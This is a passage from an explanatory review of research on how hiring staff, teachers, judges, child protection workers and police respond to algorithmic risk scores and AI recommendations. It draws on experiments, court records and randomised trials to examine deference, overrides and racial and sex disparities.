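The professionals followed both systems about equally but not very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was.

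The generic AI still changed who got the job or loan. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Such a reversal can occur even if people ignore most of the advice. Suppose a recruiter without AI chooses the woman in 52 out of 100 pairs of a woman and a man. A system then recommends the man in 80 of them. If the recruiter copies the system in one pair out of ten and decides the others as before, she will choose the woman in about 49 pairs. A low rate of agreement therefore does not show that reviewers have neutralised a biased system.

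The experiment does not show whether the warning helped, because everyone who used the generic AI was warned. Without the warning, the professionals might have followed the AI more. Even after being warned, they relied on it no less than on a system they believed to be fair.

#### Two biases that add up

The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, and overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they liked. This sounds like selective adherence, but people can agree with a system without being influenced by it, as in the triage study.

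The results fit a simpler account in which human bias and model bias add up. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted to know whether a fair AI would help people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate baseline to adjust. Reassuringly, they found no sign of this. But their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), also concludes that the two biases can intersect instead of cancelling out. Fixing the model would leave the reviewer's own preferences in place.

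Follow-up interviews suggest one reason why knowing about discrimination may not stop it. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employers and generally put the company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Only 13 people volunteered to be interviewed, so the interviews can't establish how common this reasoning is.

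Several differences could explain why these professionals followed advice so much less than the American participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. The professionals had relevant experience and knew about the bias. They also compared applicants who differed in income, education and interview performance, which gave them grounds for disagreeing with the advice, whereas the American participants chose among candidates designed to be equally good. An experiment would have to vary these conditions one at a time to find out which matters most.

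### The same wrong grade from a person or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared an AI with a human adviser, which none of these three experiments did. Teachers in Greece reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomized whether the score was attributed to an AI or to another person, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

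The technology news site Silicon Canals, which puts the number of teachers at 1,339, describes an exercise with five parts, four of them marked correct. The work deserved an eight, but the score beside it was a five. The screen showed everything teachers needed to spot the mistake, so they did not have to search for contrary evidence.

The trial measured a "grading fairness gap", the distance between a teacher's revised mark and the mark the work deserved. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, this gap was 22% larger when a harsh score was labelled as AI-generated. The figure is a relative increase in the error left after review and doesn't measure how many teachers accepted the AI's score. For example, if teachers left work one point below the mark it deserved when they thought a person had graded it, they would leave it 1.22 points below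 when they thought an AI had.

For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference. The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is therefore broader than the result supports. If teachers trusted AI more, they should also have left more of its lenient errors uncorrected. Perhaps they suspect a colleague of being too strict but assume that software applies the marking scheme evenly, though that explanation would need its own test.

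The result differs from the Dutch teacher studies, in which people followed an algorithm no more than a human expert. One possible reason is that the studies measured deference differently. Participants in the Dutch studies chose which teacher to dismiss, whereas the Greek teachers could move a mark part of the way toward the advice, so the researchers could detect partial deference that would not change a yes-or-no decision.

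The scores in the Greek trial were wrong but not biased against any group of students. They are relevant to discrimination because of the difference between harsh and lenient errors. Suppose a grader marks group A three points too low and group B three points too high, and teachers who believe the grader is human correct all but one point of each error. Equally good students in the two groups then end up two points apart. If the same scores carry an AI label and only the harsh errors become harder to correct, the gap grows to 2.22 points.

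According to Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' own grading biases is a question for future projects. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) have registered a planned experiment to test whether students' names affect the grades teachers give for identical work, and whether AI support changes this.

### Bias that remains after the advice stops

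Staff who have used discriminatory software may keep repeating its bias after their agency switches it off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue samples, and some had help from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image. After the help stopped, these participants still made the AI's mistake more often than those who had never had help.

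The images had nothing to do with race or gender. The disease was fictitious, so participants had no earlier experience of it, whereas a recruiter with 20 years of practice might be harder to influence. The researchers tested people soon after the advice stopped, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts for months.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined how a model can learn a bias from people and return it in a stronger form. Participants judged whether groups of faces were more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with this model became more inclined to choose "sad". The change appeared in the answers they gave before seeing the model's answer to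 the same question, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying its answers. The effect was stronger than when people interacted with other people.

A model can amplify a small bias without any fault in its code. Suppose caseworkers order an investigation in 53% of borderline files from foreign-born claimants and 47% of otherwise identical files from other claimants. A model that predicts the most likely decision for each group will recommend investigating every borderline file from a foreign-born claimant and none from other claimants.

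In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, most of them of white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager. This is closer to the problem in hiring, though picking a likely manager from a set of faces is not the same as rejecting an applicant.

Lasting effects would also make a system's influence harder to measure. If an agency asks experienced users of a biased system to decide some cases without it, their decisions may already reflect the bias, which would make the system seem to have little effect. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by first giving everyone the shortlist without AI. An agency can do the same only if it records its officials' decisions before it introduces the software.

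## Court records and field trials of pretrial risk scores

Green and Chen gave a judge's task to members of the public. Court records from Kentucky and Virginia, and randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah, show what judges themselves do with risk scores in real cases, where the defendant may go to jail and the judge may be held responsible for a release that ends badly.

### What the judge sees

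Pretrial risk scores, like the one in Green and Chen's experiment, estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. After an arrest, the judge usually either releases the person on a promise to return or requires a deposit first, called cash bail or money bail. Defendants who can't pay the deposit stay in jail.

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates its scores from the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if it predicts violence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, receives a printout with the scores, the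 recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and may hear from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. A sample report in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) also lists possible conditions of release, such as one phone contact a month.

Kentucky used a different tool when it reformed its bail system in 2011. A court employee phoned the judge, described the case and said whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes. To override a recommendation, the judge had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) notes that a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

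A judge who overrides a recommendation may still accept the prediction behind it. The score ranks defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's scale ran from 0 to 24 points, and the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants on those terms. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Many overrides in Kentucky may therefore have been disagreements with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

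### Kentucky's recommendation and how its effect faded

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but judges received no recommendation based on the assessment until June 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) compared the trend in bail decisions before this change with the decisions made after it. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

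These figures measure the terms of release, not the number of people in jail, since some defendants given money bail pay it. In a brief on the Kentucky and Virginia reforms, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of risk assessment tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

The Kentucky law, which was about 150 pages long, also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This probably changed the mix of defendants who came before judges, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the recommendation from other changes that month. Albright excluded those offences and used high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group. The rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants.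 Judges therefore still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise.

The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised the rate of release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the cut-off. About 16% of defendants near the cut-off would otherwise have received such a release, so the increase was five or six percentage points.

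#### Why a recommendation matters when the prediction is old news

Any judge could see without the recommendation that defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors were low-risk. Yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a release went wrong. In a slightly simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail if

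chance of misconduct if released × cost of misconduct to the judge > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention to the judge

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20%, the chance that requiring money bail leads to detention is 50%, and the judge considers being blamed for a crime three times as bad as detaining someone. The weighted risk of blame is 0.6 (20% × 3) and the weighted risk of detention is 0.5 (50% × 1), so the judge requires money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation, and blame becomes only twice as bad as detention, the weighted risk of blame drops to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the predicted risk of misconduct is still 20%.

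This resembles the moral buffer that Cummings described, except that here it led to more lenient decisions. The evidence is indirect because Albright observed judges' decisions but not their motives. A judge might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature.

### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about ten percentage points more likely to avoid it, although everyone in this group had the same recommendation. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference was statistically significant and also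 appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so a racial gap would have existed even if judges had never overridden a recommendation. Albright estimates that this gap would have been 3.3 points, compared with the actual gap of 9.3 points.

Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect on Black and white defendants came from differences between judges rather than from selective adherence by individual judges. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who came before the same judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants.

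An invented example shows how this can happen. Two judges each decide 1,000 low-risk cases. In the first judge's county, 5% of defendants are Black, and the judge follows the lenient recommendation 60% of the time regardless of race. In the second county, 30% are Black, and the judge follows it 40% of the time, again regardless of race. Across both counties, about 52% of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 43% of Black defendants.

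The harm to Black defendants is the same either way, but the remedy is different. Training judges to treat the defendants in front of them alike would do little about a gap between counties. The judges may still be biased, since a judge may be harsher towards everyone because of who lives in the county. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places. The gap could also come from differences in judges' experience or in competition for their seats.

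Stevenson's earlier study is consistent with this. It found that the reform had no remaining effect on racial disparities after allowing for different trends in different courts. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, attributes the disparities to the risk assessment tools and suggests the state might rebuild the algorithm. A new algorithm would not fix a gap that comes from differences between counties in how often judges follow its recommendations. The 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer has a section on race, so the earlier result on race deserves some caution.

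### Misconduct that nobody can observe

None of this shows whether the overrides were good decisions. Judging them requires knowing what each defendant would have done if released, and courts learn this only about the people they release. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as high-risk and predicts that half of them would commit misconduct if released. The judge overrides the tool and releases 40 of them, and eight (20%) commit misconduct. The other 60 stay in jail, so the court's records can't show how many of them would have committed misconduct. If 42 would have, the tool's prediction was right, and the judge was very good at picking the exceptions. If only 12 would have, the tool greatly exaggerated the risk, and the judge did no better than choosing 40 people at random.

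One way around the problem is to study courts that assign cases to judges almost at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and nine commit misconduct, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 17 do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, the 20 additional people account for eight cases of misconduct. Their 40% rate gives some idea of the risk among those the strict judge detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used random assignment to estimate average risk by race in New York City. They concluded that differences in risk could not explain about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants.

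### Two randomised trials

Another solution is to randomise the advice. In Dane County, clerks calculated the PSA for every arrestee but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A different clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which number a case received. The 2020 analysis covers 1,891 people.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a second trial, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the officer's sworn statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. For a random selection of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

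The table compares the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including cases where the judges never saw them. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and shares.

| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
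| Cash bail when the PSA recommended against such release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

The columns with the PSA hidden show how often judges agree with the tool without seeing it, a baseline that most agencies lack. Judges in Dane County agreed with the tool in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, so seeing it accounts for about six percentage points.

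Agreement also rose by about six points in Utah, but the consequences for defendants differed. In Dane County, the judges became somewhat more lenient when the PSA recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail. The two changes cancelled out, which is why in 2020 Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA to begin with, and its recommendations only made them more lenient. They released about five more people in every 100 without cash bail, but still required it for 72% of the people for whom the PSA advised against it.

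#### Accuracy

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the Dane County trial to test whether the PSA improved judges' decisions. Randomisation avoids the selective-labels problem for this comparison. The number of people who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in the groups with and without the PSA. Subtracting the people who were released and did stay out of trouble gives the number who received cash bail needlessly. If judges correctly release 620 people out of 1,000 with the tool and 600 out of 1,000 without it, the tool has spared about 20 people needless bail, whatever the unknown total is.

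In the trial's preliminary data, 53.1% of arrestees were released without cash bail and committed no new crime when the judge had the PSA, compared with 52.4% when the judge did not. The share who were released and then committed a new crime was 21.3% with the PSA and 22.4% without it. These differences could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

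The researchers also compared the judges' decisions with using the PSA alone. No court tried this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the range showed that using the PSA alone would have led to cash bail for more people who did not need it, and to more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

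This finding is about the PSA's cash bail recommendations, and it doesn't prove that judges rank defendants better than the PSA does. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of the arrestees, and judges imposed it on about 25%. A tool with a lower threshold for cash bail will recommend it for more harmless people, however well it ranks defendants. A county could change the threshold without changing the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration based on interim data.

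Their measure counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed misconduct if released without it, even if the bail does nothing to prevent it. In the 2026 paper, Imai and colleagues argue that ordinary risk scores have the same limitation. Some people would be arrested again whether or not a judge required cash bail, and others only if the judge required it, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. A judge who overrides a high score because bail would not help may be right even if the prediction is accurate.

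#### Race and sex

Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences in bail decisions in Dane County. Judges imposed cash bail on 27.3% of non-white and 23.4% of white arrestees without the PSA, and on 26.3% and 25.0% with it. The gap narrowed from 3.9 points to 1.3, but the trial was too small to rule out that the PSA widens the gap by about five points or narrows it by about ten.

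The PSA does not use sex as an input, but it may have widened the gap between men and women. Cash bail fell from 21% to 16% for women and rose from 26% to 28% for men. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and report that the PSA may have led to more lenient decisions for women at every level of risk and to stricter ones only for men with high scores. If this holds in the complete data, judges were using the same scores differently for men and women.

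### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

Albright cites a 2018 estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that using an algorithm to make bail decisions could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. Courts that let judges override the algorithm lose some of this gain unless the judges have relevant information the algorithm doesn't use.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who overrode algorithmic bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

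The successful judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Judges in general became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. A judge who fears blame has a reason to respond to such news, even though it is irrelevant to the next defendant.

This does not necessarily contradict the Dane County result, in which the judges did better than the tool. The two studies involve different courts and tools, and Dane County's recommendation was unusually severe by its judges' standards. A judge can improve on a harsh threshold just by being more lenient, without being good at telling which defendants are dangerous. Ben-Michael and colleagues found little sign of this skill when they looked at the overrides separately.

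If a few judges override risk scores well and most do not, the average result is little help to a court deciding whether to allow overrides. Forbidding them would waste the good judges' judgment, while allowing them freely would let through many that are no better than random. A court could compare its judges' results and give each judge feedback, but it would first have to correct for selective labels, since outcomes are observed only for defendants who are released. Without that correction, a judge who releases only the safest defendants would look the most accurate.

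#### Overrides with a different purpose in Virginia

Judges in Virginia use a risk score at sentencing, after a conviction. It was meant to keep people who were unlikely to reoffend out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that the score did not reduce reoffending, partly because of how judges used it.

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants often have high risk scores. Virginia judges systematically gave them lighter sentences anyway. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable, although this leniency would be a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime. Stevenson and Doleac point out that researchers who ignore culpability may overestimate how often judges mispredict reoffending.

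They found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state. But in the courts that seemed to use it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. As in Kentucky, the effect on racial disparities depended on which courts took up the tool, though here heavier use was associated with a wider gap.

### Do judges defer, ignore or choose?

Judges mostly decide for themselves whether to follow risk scores. They do not ignore the scores, because random assignment changed how often they agreed with the PSA in both trials, but the change was small and judges still often overrode the tool. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the sentencing score and were divided in their attitudes to it. Interviews and observations reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) show that court staff also hold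 mixed opinions of risk scores and that some use them much more than others.

Such variation makes it risky to apply one county's result to another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examined how these differences could distort the estimated average effect. A trial with six judges could show a large effect if they follow the tool closely, but none if they are sceptical of it.

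Judges in Kentucky followed the recommendation less as the years passed, which also fits poorly with the idea that people grow complacent as they get used to a system. Perhaps they never came to regard it as reliable, since they rarely learn whether a person they detained would have been safe to release.

Because of selective labels, the trials can't show how often judges followed the PSA when it was wrong. The six-point rise in agreement could include both corrected mistakes and new ones. In Dane County these seem to have roughly cancelled out, since accuracy did not change.

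The pressure to follow a recommendation may also depend on whether it is lenient or harsh. In Kentucky, judges could use a lenient recommendation to deflect blame for a release, but a judge who overrides a harsh one is more open to blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

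## Override records and interviews from agencies and employers

Child protection agencies, police forces and prisons also use risk scores, and some have records of how often their staff depart from them. The rates vary widely. In one Pennsylvania county, child protection workers disagreed with the software about a third of the time, while Spanish police accept their software's assessment in about 19 cases out of 20. These rates alone can't establish whether either group is exercising independent judgment.

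### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports that a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may be neglected, hotline staff decide whether the county should investigate the family. An investigation can protect a child, but it is intrusive and can end with the child's removal from home. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records of the family's past contact with child protection, courts, jails and other services.

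The first version predicted whether somebody would report a child again if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care if it did. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. If the foster care score reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag. A supervisor could still overrule the flag, but had to document the reasons.

The procedure made workers less likely to defer to the tool. Workers assessed the report and wrote their own recommendation before they ran the tool. They had also heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and could open the county records themselves.

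### What staff did when the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The database often returned a zero when a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study errors that they could not ethically have planted in a real child protection system.

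Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the correct score was higher and about 30% if it was not. Families who should have received a mandatory flag were about equally likely to face an investigation whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

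Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly given a mandatory flag, compared with 66% for all mandatory flags. Some of the investigations of wrongly flagged families were probably commission errors, but the study can't show how many, because staff investigated about 45% of all reports and would have investigated some of these families anyway.

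Later outcomes suggest that staff were right to investigate families whose displayed scores were too low. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who visited these families did not see the scores, so they were not just repeating the tool's prediction.

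But staff may not have noticed that the tool was wrong. A worker who relied on the call and the family's records, and barely looked at the score, would have made much the same decisions. The tool does seem to have had some effect, since the share of the highest-risk families sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But the share also rose among those whose displayed score was far too low, which suggests that the displayed score did not cause the increase. Perhaps having the tool made staff pay more attention to family history.

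De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the correct information in the original records and had learned to screen reports without a score. They leave open whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. That question matters more the longer an agency uses a tool, because fewer of its staff will have worked without one.

### Racial gaps with and without workers' discretion

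Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed every child with a score of at least 15, the start of the tool's "high risk" band, would be investigated. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table uses the corrected figures.

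| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only (hypothetical) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap would have been more than twice as large if the county had let the tool decide. County officials called the research "hypothetical" because staff can always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The choice of cut-off might also explain part of the difference between the tool's gap and the workers' gap. At a cut-off of 15, the tool would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. The last row makes this explanation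 less likely, because a tool that acted only on mandatory flags would have investigated far fewer children than the workers did and still produced a larger gap.

A more important limitation is that the gap was almost the same before the county had the tool. Workers may have kept deciding as they always had rather than correcting the tool's disparities. The comparison is a good argument against automating these decisions, but it doesn't show that workers did better with the tool than they had without it.

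Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with a tool acting alone "purely theoretical". They use 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Before the launch, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The change came mostly from high-risk reports, where the mandatory flag makes investigation the default.

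In this case, a rule that discourages overrides may have reduced inequality, perhaps by making decisions more consistent across workers. The estimate assumes that the gap would not have narrowed without the tool, and two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The corrected figures in the table show a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but they count children instead of reports and cover fewer years. Both studies could be right, since workers may have used their discretion to prevent the large gap that automation would have caused, while the flag made them treat high-risk families more alike.

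A smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved, because the county could have narrowed it by failing to investigate children in danger. The evidence on accuracy is fragile. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They counted an investigation as correct if someone soon reported the child again or the child later entered foster care. Workers said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as a house without food, so this measure may not reflect their aim.

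Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode 21% of mandatory flags, while figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply 34%. The studies used different periods and different versions of the data. Differences in counting are likely to make override rates vary at least this much between agencies.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny County introduced its tool for all staff at once, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers listened to each report and then looked up the score, which was available only for a randomly chosen group of families. They discussed each case until they agreed on what to do.

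The teams did not have to use or follow the score. Their training included examples in which the score would be misleading, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no earlier record. The score appears in the notes from their meetings for at least 73% of the cases where the teams could see it.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. They found no significant effect on new reports or on removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect even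 fairly large changes in removals.

Seeing the score changed which families teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores, but it did not make them investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. A manager who looked only at how often staff agreed with the tool would have wrongly concluded that they were ignoring it. When teams decided not to investigate, the children had fewer signs of harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

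The score may have helped by leaving teams more attention for the current allegation, since it summarised a long history that they would otherwise have had to piece together. With the score, teams wrote more in their meeting notes about who had custody, the other children in the home and what was new in the family's situation. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty.

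The trial also found that, without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be the subject of an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the score, the two rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller.

These results may not apply to an official who works alone under time pressure. The Colorado teams discussed every case, knew what information went into the score, and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

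### Scores that officials usually accept

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. Women with high scores may receive regular patrols and a place in a shelter, while those with low scores get less help. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that officers accept about 95% of the scores, although they are taught that they can overrule a score when the evidence warrants it.

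Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, studied the system from outside after the Spanish government did not accept its offer of a free internal audit. The two reports may rely on the same count, so they may not confirm the figure independently.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022. The officers accepted VioGén's score of "low risk" and gave her no further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. This was an omission error, but nobody knows whether the officers would have decided differently without VioGén.

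People who know the system disagree about why officers accept its scores so often. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely on the result blindly. Professor López-Ossorio told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it greatly reduces the bias in their subjective judgments.

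#### Catalonia's prison score

Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the result is central to parole applications. In the full version, staff assess 43 items. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm* says that in most cases staff "seem to simply accept by default" the result. This wording is weaker evidence than the figure for VioGén, because "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

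The tool's accuracy would not justify accepting its ratings automatically. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an official study from 2014 that found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. If these terms have their usual meaning, the tool rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. If 20 of 100 prisoners would reoffend after release, the tool would flag about 15 of them and about 34 of the other 80, so about 70% of its flags would be false.

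However, overriding the tool more often might not improve decisions. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If so, officials who trusted their own judgment more might keep more people in prison without preventing more crime.

Workload may be a greater problem than deference. Of 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Staff had either not yet assessed them or let the assessment expire after six months. Override rates leave these prisoners out because staff had no valid score to override. Staff who struggle to complete assessments on time are also unlikely to have time to question the results.

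#### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The clerk had to choose from fixed answers to questions that looked open-ended, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. A third of unemployed people received the third profile, which gave them the least access to help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, say that the system deprived people of a right of appeal.

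AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks who considered profiling useless but still left the profiles unchanged were not showing excessive trust in the system. The government later decided to abolish it.

### Why staff may override so few scores

An acceptance rate of 95% can occur with very good or very bad oversight. Suppose officers in each of three police forces review 1,000 scores and override 50. For simplicity, each score is either right or wrong, and overriding a wrong score corrects it.

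| | Wrong scores | Wrong scores overridden | Correct scores overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful officers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Good system, careless overrides | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Poor system, few overrides | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

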